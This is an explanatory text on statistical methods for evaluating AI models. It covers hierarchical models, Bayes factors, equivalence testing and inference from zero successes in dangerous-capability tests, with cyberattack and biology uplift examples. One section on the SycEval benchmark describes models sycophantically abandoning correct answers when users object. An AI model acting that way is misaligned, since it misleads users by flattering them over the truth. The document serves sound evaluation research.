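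NIST tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the ordinary standard error gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Running each question several times narrows the intervals for generalized accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model narrowed them further on GPQA-Diamond and gave similar accuracy estimates.

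A mixed model is a hierarchical logistic model that estimates some terms freely and treats others as draws from a shared distribution. An analyst can fit NIST's models without Bayesian methods, by using maximum likelihood and reporting confidence intervals, with no prior on the baseline or the standard deviations. The models gain precision from additional assumptions about how questions vary. NIST claims this gain only for models that are "well specified", meaning that those assumptions fit the data.

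Mixed models can also show what kind of extra testing would help. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. Compared with the argument task, their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Adding new questions would therefore help more on the table task, while repeating runs would help more on the argument task.

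The estimated difficulties can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels that question writers assigned were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

### When more tasks do not help

An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives an AI model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fitted Bayesian hierarchical models to 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks. The runs covered 54 AI models, counting each reasoning-effort setting separately, and 13 scaffolds.

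They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks the AI models themselves, as opposed to particular combinations of model and scaffold. For n tasks and s scaffolds, their measure of reliability is

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n + V_MS/s + 3.29/(n × s))

V_M is the variance between AI models on the log-odds scale. V_MT measures how much some models do relatively better on particular tasks, and V_MS does the same for scaffolds. The variance left over in a single result is 3.29. R is 1 if the ranking would be the same with any tasks and scaffolds, and near 0 if the ranking is mostly noise.

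Suppose all three variances equal 1 and the evaluator uses two scaffolds. With 50 tasks, R is 0.64. With unlimited tasks, R rises only to 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the V_MS/2 term. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks raises R to 0.78.

The real benchmarks showed the same pattern. Reliability for ranking AI models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability for ranking combinations of model and scaffold was already between 0.94 and 0.99, because differences due to the scaffold then count as real differences between the systems.

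Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for about $8,100, while the full set costs more than $47,000.

To check their ranking, they compared it with four outside benchmarks. The average agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by plain average scores. This is encouraging but uncertain, because three of the comparisons included only six or seven AI models.

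The main weakness is that each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so V_MS is hard to estimate. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings under different scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The ceilings also depend on which AI models are in the comparison. If the models are about equally good, V_M is small and even a well-designed benchmark will rank them unreliably.

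### The prior on the spread

Any hierarchical model has the same difficulty when there are few groups. Suppose an agent attempts each of three tasks ten times and succeeds 9, 6 and 3 times. The table compares three shared distributions, all with a mean of 60%.

| Shared distribution | Standard deviation between tasks | Relative probability of the results | Estimate for the task with 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
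| Beta(1.2, 0.8) | 28 points | 0.77 | 85% |
| Beta(6, 4) | 15 points | 1 | 75% |
| Beta(60, 40) | 5 points | 0.48 | 63% |

The results are about twice as probable under the second distribution as under the third, which is weak evidence. Yet the estimate for the first task differs by 12 points between them. With three tasks, the prior on the spread therefore strongly influences the estimate.

With the HalfNormal(0.1) prior from the first HiBayES analysis, the estimate for the task with nine successes would end up only slightly above 60%, because the prior strongly favors small differences between tasks. Near 60%, a standard deviation of 15 points is about 0.6 in log-odds, six times the prior's scale. In the original analysis, coding and reasoning differed by 37 points, and thousands of answers were enough to override the prior, but 20 questions per domain would not be. For individual GAIA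 tasks, Luettgau and colleagues used a looser prior with a scale of 0.5. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting, which would show an evaluator how small a difference between domains HalfNormal(0.1) implies.

Empirical Bayes avoids choosing this prior, but it treats the estimated spread as exact. *Exact and efficient inference for Partial Bayes problems* (2018) shows that with few groups, standard empirical Bayes intervals contain the true value less often than stated.

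*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a simulation to show how a prior can determine the result. Two AI models, A and B, attempt three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both have a true success rate of 50% on every task, except that B's is 52.5% on the smallest. In the simulated results, B gets 115 of 200 right on the smallest task, and every other score is exactly 50%.

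The bootstrap's 95% interval for A's average minus B's is −5.9 to +1.0 points, which includes zero. The hierarchical model's interval is −2.1 to −0.3 points, and Longjohn and colleagues conclude that the model correctly identifies B as better.

But the two AI models had different priors, each worth about 4,000 questions, centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B. Before any results came in, the 95% interval for the difference ran from about −3.9 to −1.1 points. If both priors are centred on 50%, the same results give an interval from about −1.0 to +0.8 points. So the conclusion came from the priors, and the example doesn't show that hierarchical models detect differences better.

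Longjohn and colleagues also analysed an image benchmark with 19 tasks, each with at least 711 test items, using simulated answers that matched the published scores. The two methods gave similar results. The interval for the difference between the top two models was −0.1 to 0.8 points with the bootstrap and −0.3 to 0.9 points with the hierarchical model.

### Outliers

Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but it can hide a task whose success rate really does differ from the others. This matters most in tests for dangerous skills, where the important finding may be that an agent can reliably do a single task.

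Suppose an agent fails nearly all of a set of hacking tasks, and the fitted distribution of success rates across tasks is Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5%. On one task it succeeds in three of three runs. The hierarchical estimate for that task is 4/23, or 17%, with a 95% interval that ends at about 35%. If the agent's true success rate on that task is 95%, the whole interval is far too low. Even 20 successes in 20 runs would raise the estimate only to 53%.

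The evaluator can detect the problem by checking how probable the result is under the fitted distribution. A task drawn from Beta(1, 19) has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of three successes in three runs. In a set of 50 tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once is only about 3%, so the shape of the distribution is probably wrong.

One remedy is to use a mixture of distributions. Suppose 95% of tasks have success rates drawn from Beta(1, 19) and 5% have rates drawn from a flat distribution. After three successes in three runs, the probability that the task belongs to the flat group is 95%, and its estimated success rate is 77%, compared with 17% under Beta(1, 19) alone. If the evaluator assumes that only 1% of tasks belong to the flat group, the estimate is 67%.

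The results may not show that share. Tironi and colleagues allowed mixtures of up to four Beta distributions, but with five runs per question, their selection rule gave a single distribution in every fit to the 3,600 science questions. An evaluator looking for rare abilities should therefore report each task's raw counts next to the hierarchical estimates and rerun any surprising task.

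## Testing whether a capability is absent or two models are equal

Evaluators sometimes need to show that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, or that a new model is no better than an old one. They often base such claims on a result that was not statistically significant, but a result can miss significance because the test was too short to detect a real difference.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37, so an evaluator could truthfully write that the two versions did not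 differ significantly, even though, with flat priors, there is a 90% probability that the later version has the higher success rate.

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes biologists whose theory predicted that a mutation would be equally common in two groups of bacteria. The two observed rates were close, and the biologists wanted to know how strongly the data supported equality. The usual test did not reject equality, but it could not measure the strength of that support.

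### Bayes factors and point nulls

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor = P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)

The posterior odds of H₁ against H₂ are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂). If a hypothesis leaves a success rate open, P(data | H) is the likelihood averaged over the hypothesis's prior for that rate, not the likelihood at the best-fitting rate. A hypothesis that allows many rates therefore has a low P(data | H) if most of them fit the data badly.

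A point null hypothesis gives an unknown quantity one exact value, such as a difference of zero. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so it can count for or against a point null. The statistician Harold Jeffreys, who developed the method in the 1930s, proposed verbal labels for Bayes factors of different sizes, and Kass and Raftery adjusted them.

| Strength of evidence | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery |
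|---|---|---|
| Barely worth mentioning | 1 to 3.2 | 1 to 3 |
| "Substantial" (Jeffreys) or "positive" (Kass and Raftery) | 3.2 to 10 | 3 to 20 |
| Strong | 10 to 100 | 20 to 150 |
| "Decisive" or "very strong" | over 100 | over 150 |

The labels are rough, and the right standard depends on the stakes. Kass and Raftery cite an argument that a court should convict a defendant on forensic evidence alone only if the posterior odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to 1.

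### Twenty questions that only one model got right

Suppose models A and B take the same test. Of the 20 questions that only one model solves, A solves 14 and B solves six. The questions that both solve or both fail don't help show which model is better. Let φ (phi) be the probability that A is the one that succeeds when only one model solves a question. If the models are equally good, φ is 50%.

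The sign test treats the 20 questions as tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, has a probability of 0.12, so the difference is not significant.

A flat prior on φ gives the posterior Beta(15, 7), under which the probability that φ exceeds 50% is 0.96. This looks like good evidence that A is better.

Under the point null, the probability of 14 wins for A is C(20, 14)/2²⁰, or 3.7%. Under the flat prior, every number of wins from 0 to 20 is equally probable, so the probability of 14 is 1/21, or 4.8%. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, 1.3 in favour of a difference, which is very weak evidence.

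The 0.96 and the 1.3 are consistent. A flat prior gives no probability to φ being exactly 50%, so the 0.96 is the probability that A is better, assuming the models differ. The Bayes factor of 1.3 compares the hypothesis that they differ with the hypothesis that they are equal. An evaluator who started with a 50% probability that the models are equal would now have 44% for equality, 54% for A being better and 2% for B being better.

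The p-value is larger than 0.04 mainly because it counts uneven splits in both directions. The one-sided p-value is 0.058.

A different prior could raise the Bayes factor, but not by much. Even the best-fitting value of φ, 70%, makes the 14–6 split only 5.2 times as probable as equality does.

### Lindley's paradox

The prior on φ under the hypothesis that the models differ strongly affects the Bayes factor. The table compares four priors for the same 14–6 split.

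| Prior on φ if the models differ | Probability that A is better, if they differ | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10), mostly between 29% and 71% | 90% | 1.6 |
| Flat | 96% | 1.3 |
| Beta(½, ½) | 96% | 0.91 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1), three quarters of it below 5% or above 95% | 97% | 0.28 |

As the prior spreads towards the extremes, the evidence for A over B gets slightly stronger, but the evidence for any difference weakens and eventually becomes evidence for equality. Under the last prior, the evaluator expects one model to win nearly all the questions if the models differ. A 14–6 split fits that expectation worse than it fits equality, so the data favour equality by 3.6 to 1.

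The same conflict appears on large tests even with a flat prior. Suppose there are 10,000 questions that only one model got right, and A got 5,099 of them. The sign test rejects equality at the 5% level (p = 0.049), and the flat prior gives a 98% probability that A is better. Yet the Bayes factor favours equality by about 11 to 1. It compares equality with an average over all values of φ from 0% to 100%, and most of those values make a split this close to even very unlikely.

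Dennis Lindley drew attention to this conflict in 1957, and it is now known as Lindley's paradox or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives a formula for measurements that follow a bell curve. If the prior for the true mean has the same standard deviation as a single measurement, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is

B₀₁ = √(1 + n) × e^(−n t² / (2(1 + n)))

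where n is the number of measurements and t is the distance of their average from the null value, in standard errors. At t = 1.96 the p-value is always 0.05, but the square root keeps growing with n. With 16,818 measurements, B₀₁ reaches 19, so an analyst who started at even odds would be 95% sure of a null hypothesis that the significance test rejects. If the analyst initially considered the null ten times as probable as the alternative, 164 measurements would be enough.

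The formula also applies to a single measurement if n is instead the ratio of the prior's variance to the measurement's. A wide enough prior therefore favours the null whatever the data. Robert doesn't find this paradoxical, because an analyst with no idea what the alternative predicts has no basis for choosing it. He also points out that if there were a real difference, t would keep rising as a test grew rather than stay at 1.96, and both methods would eventually reject the null.

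An evaluator who uses a Bayes factor should choose a prior that reflects how far apart the two models could realistically be, and also report the result for narrower and wider priors.

Small tests also provide little support for equality, even when the results are evenly split. If A and B each got ten of the 20 questions, the flat prior would give a Bayes factor of only 3.7 for equality, whereas a split of 18 to 2 would give a factor of 263 against it. A factor of 20 for equality would require an even split of about 630 questions.

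### Practical equivalence

In Robert's view, an exact value is worth testing only if there was a reason to single it out before seeing the data. Some AI tests meet this condition. A model that knows nothing about a subject should get 25% on four-option questions, and moving a model to different servers should leave its success rate unchanged. But two separately trained models will hardly ever have exactly the same success rate, so we can be almost certain before testing them that they differ.

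In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) make this objection to point nulls in general. They replace the single value with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories, the region covers differences of up to one percentage point in either direction. The analyst then reports the posterior probabilities that the first classifier is better by more than a point, that the second is, and that the difference lies inside the region.

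One study compared ten pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets. A conventional test found no significant difference in 341 of the 540 comparisons. In 74 of those, the probability of practical equivalence was above 95%. The other 267, about four fifths of the non-significant results, were undecided because the data did not support any conclusion. Of the 74 equivalences, 40 came from one pair, a decision-tree program and a modified version of it. Among the 199 comparisons with a significant difference, six showed practical equivalence and 51 were undecided.

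These gains come more from the region than from Bayes' rule. Benavoli and colleagues chose a prior that makes their posterior numerically identical to the distribution behind the conventional test. A frequentist can also use the region by running two one-sided tests (TOST). The first tests whether the difference is above the lower limit, and the second tests whether it is below the upper limit. If both are significant, the analyst may declare equivalence.

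The evaluator still has to choose the limits of the equivalence region, and should do so before seeing the results, because any two models count as equivalent if the region is wide enough. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) leaves the choice to the analyst's experience and acknowledges that no choice is uniquely correct.

Showing that two models are equivalent takes more questions when the equivalence region is narrower. Suppose the 14–6 split came from a test of 100 questions, so that A scored eight points higher than B. With a flat prior on the outcomes, the probability is about 93% that A is better by more than one point, 4% that the models are within a point of each other, and 3% that B is better by more than a point. Even a 10–10 split would give only about a 17% probability of equivalence. If the models disagree on a fifth of the questions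 and their scores tie exactly, reaching 95% takes about 7,700 questions for a region of one point either way and about 300 for a region of five points either way.

### Showing that a change of wording has no effect

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) needed evidence of this kind when examining SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, or a model's tendency to give up a right answer when a user objects. They found that models agreed with the user far more often when the objection named an alternative answer. SycEval's two strongest levels of objection already name one, so naming it again should make no difference. They also tested whether it matters if the instruction to answer concisely comes with the question or with the objection.

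| Change | Model | Items | Estimated effect, in points | Equivalence limits | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an answer, objection with a justification | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | +5.9 | ±11.4 | 2.64 |
| Naming an answer, objection with a citation | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | +4.3 | ±9.0 | 3.95 |
| Moving the instruction | Qwen3-4B | 196 | +0.7 | ±4.5 | 11.89 |

Gupta and colleagues call the first result inconclusive and say the second favours no effect. They treat only the third as a confirmed null, because it also passed an equivalence test (p = 0.04) with limits they had set in advance. This reading is sensible, since limits of 9 or 11 points would not rule out effects that matter in this kind of benchmark.

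The study doesn't state the prior behind its Bayes factors, which makes them hard to interpret. With a prior like the one in Robert's formula, the largest possible Bayes factor is √(1 + n), or 6.3 for 39 items, 5.4 for 28 and 14.0 for 196. With that prior, 11.89 is close to the maximum for 196 items. But doubling the prior's width would raise that Bayes factor to about 24, and halving the width would lower it to about 6. Depending on the width, the evidence could be either "positive" or "strong" on Kass and Raftery's scale.

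Their multiple-choice tests show why they were right not to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Moving the instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's rate of giving in by 7.8 percentage points in a compressed version (p = 0.10) and by 11.1 points in the full-precision version (p = 0.046).

### Zero successes

An evaluator looking for a dangerous skill may see no successes at all. With a flat prior, n failures in n independent attempts give the posterior Beta(1, n + 1). The probability that the true success rate θ is above some level t then has a simple form:

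P(θ > t | n failures) = (1 − t)^(n + 1)

| Failures in a row | Probability that θ > 5% | Probability that θ > 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 57% | 90% |
| 20 | 34% | 81% |
| 58 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 298 | below 0.001% | 5.0% |

With a flat prior, after 20 failures there is about a one in three chance that the model succeeds more than 5% of the time. That probability drops below 5% only after 58 failures. The frequentist calculation is almost identical. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time, and the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval falls below 5% after 59 failures. The Bayesian calculation requires one fewer failure because the flat prior acts as one extra failure.

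The 34% depends heavily on the prior. Before any trials, the flat prior assigns a 95% probability to θ exceeding 5%, which is a strange assumption about a skill that no model has yet shown. With a Beta(½, ½) prior, the probability is 15% after 20 failures and falls below 5% after 38.

A point null changes the result far more. Suppose the evaluator initially gives a 50% probability to the model being unable to do the task (θ = 0) and spreads the rest evenly over all success rates. The probability of 20 failures in 20 attempts is 1 under the null and 1/21 under the flat alternative, so the Bayes factor for inability is 21. The probability that θ exceeds 5% falls to 1.5%.

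A language model picks its words partly at random, so θ may never be exactly zero. But no feasible test could distinguish a success rate of one in a billion from zero, and "it either has some chance or essentially none" is a reasonable description of many skills. The same 20 failures can thus support a probability of 34% or 1.5%, depending on the prior, so an evaluator who reports either number should also state the prior.

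The attempts also have to be independent. If the 20 attempts were five runs on each of four tasks, and the model either always solves a task or never does, they amount to only four trials. With a flat prior, the probability that the model can solve more than 5% of such tasks would then be 0.95⁵, or 77%.

### Capability thresholds and the cost of each error

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The frameworks tend to describe these levels in words, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to make a weapon, so an evaluator has to decide which tasks represent the ability and what success rate on them would cross the threshold.

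The analyst next chooses how probable a conclusion must be before accepting it. Benavoli and colleagues set this threshold by comparing how bad it is to reach a wrong conclusion with how bad it is to reach none. In their example, a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as none, so the analyst should accept a conclusion only when its probability is above 95%.

For dangerous skills, the two possible errors have very different costs. Missing a real ability may lead a company to release a model without the protection it needs, while a false alarm delays a product or adds unnecessary restrictions. If a miss costs C times as much as a false alarm, treating the ability as absent has the lower expected cost only when

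P(ability is present) < 1 / (1 + C)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the capability can be declared absent once the probability that it is present falls below 50%. Taking "present" to mean a success rate above 5%, this happens under a flat prior after 13 failures and no successes. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the limit is about 2%, and it takes 76 failures. Under the prior that gives a 50% probability to θ = 0, 18 failures are enough even at the stricter limit. The prior can therefore matter as much as how the two errors are weighted, and a developer could choose a prior that clears its own model. Setting the prior and the weights before the test, and publishing them, would make this harder.

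A significance test with a threshold of 0.05 ignores how serious each kind of error is. If the null hypothesis is that the ability is absent, the test limits the false alarm rate to 5% but does not limit the rate of misses, which are usually more serious.

### When the test does not draw out the ability

These calculations concern the success rate under the test conditions. A model might do better with different instructions, better tools or more computing time. On The Last Ones, the evaluators allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and The Decoder reports that performance was still improving at that limit. So 3 out of 10 may understate what Claude Mythos Preview could do with more tokens.

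The possibility of a faulty test limits how much any number of failures can prove. Take the evaluator who gives a 50% probability to θ = 0, and add a 10% chance that the set-up hides whatever ability the model has, perhaps because a tool is broken. In that case the model fails every attempt, whatever its true ability. As failures accumulate, the evaluator can rule out an ability that a working test would have revealed, but not one that the test hides. The probability that the model's real success rate exceeds 5% levels off at

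(0.10 × 0.475) / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 8.6%

Here 0.475 is the prior probability that θ exceeds 5%. More attempts cannot bring the result below 8.6%, which is well above the 2% limit for a miss that is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. To get below 2%, the evaluator would have to reduce the chance of a faulty set-up from 10% to about 2%. Useful checks include giving the model easier tasks that need the same tools, and increasing its compute until the results stop improving.

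Measuring partial progress also helps when there are no complete successes. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A model that regularly gets halfway through an attack is a greater concern than one that fails at the first step, though the count of completed attacks would be zero for both.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

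Some thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, so evaluators have to test people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

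The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, with a one-sided p-value of 0.76. This doesn't show that AI was no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and so few people succeeded that the trial was unlikely to detect a smaller effect. They estimated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

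After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian hierarchical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. For the core tasks, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.32 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. For a new, similar task, the estimated ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI would help.

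Pooling makes a large difference here. With flat priors, the counts of four and five alone give about a 36% probability that AI raised the completion rate. The increase to 78% comes from the individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Using this information is reasonable, since nine completions provide very little evidence. But the researchers chose the analysis after the main result was known, and five tasks are few for estimating how much AI's effect varies between tasks.

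The results for partial progress were similar. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the average benefit was probably modest, because the credible interval excludes increases above 2.6-fold. But the interval includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. How reassuring this is depends on how large an increase a developer's threshold allows, and the trial had no prespecified region of practical equivalence.

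The participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and newer models or more practised users could change it.

AI had a much clearer effect on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, and the adjusted accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4. Answering questions and writing code don't require the manual skill of laboratory work, so a developer whose threshold concerns laboratory work can't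 use this result in place of the trial.
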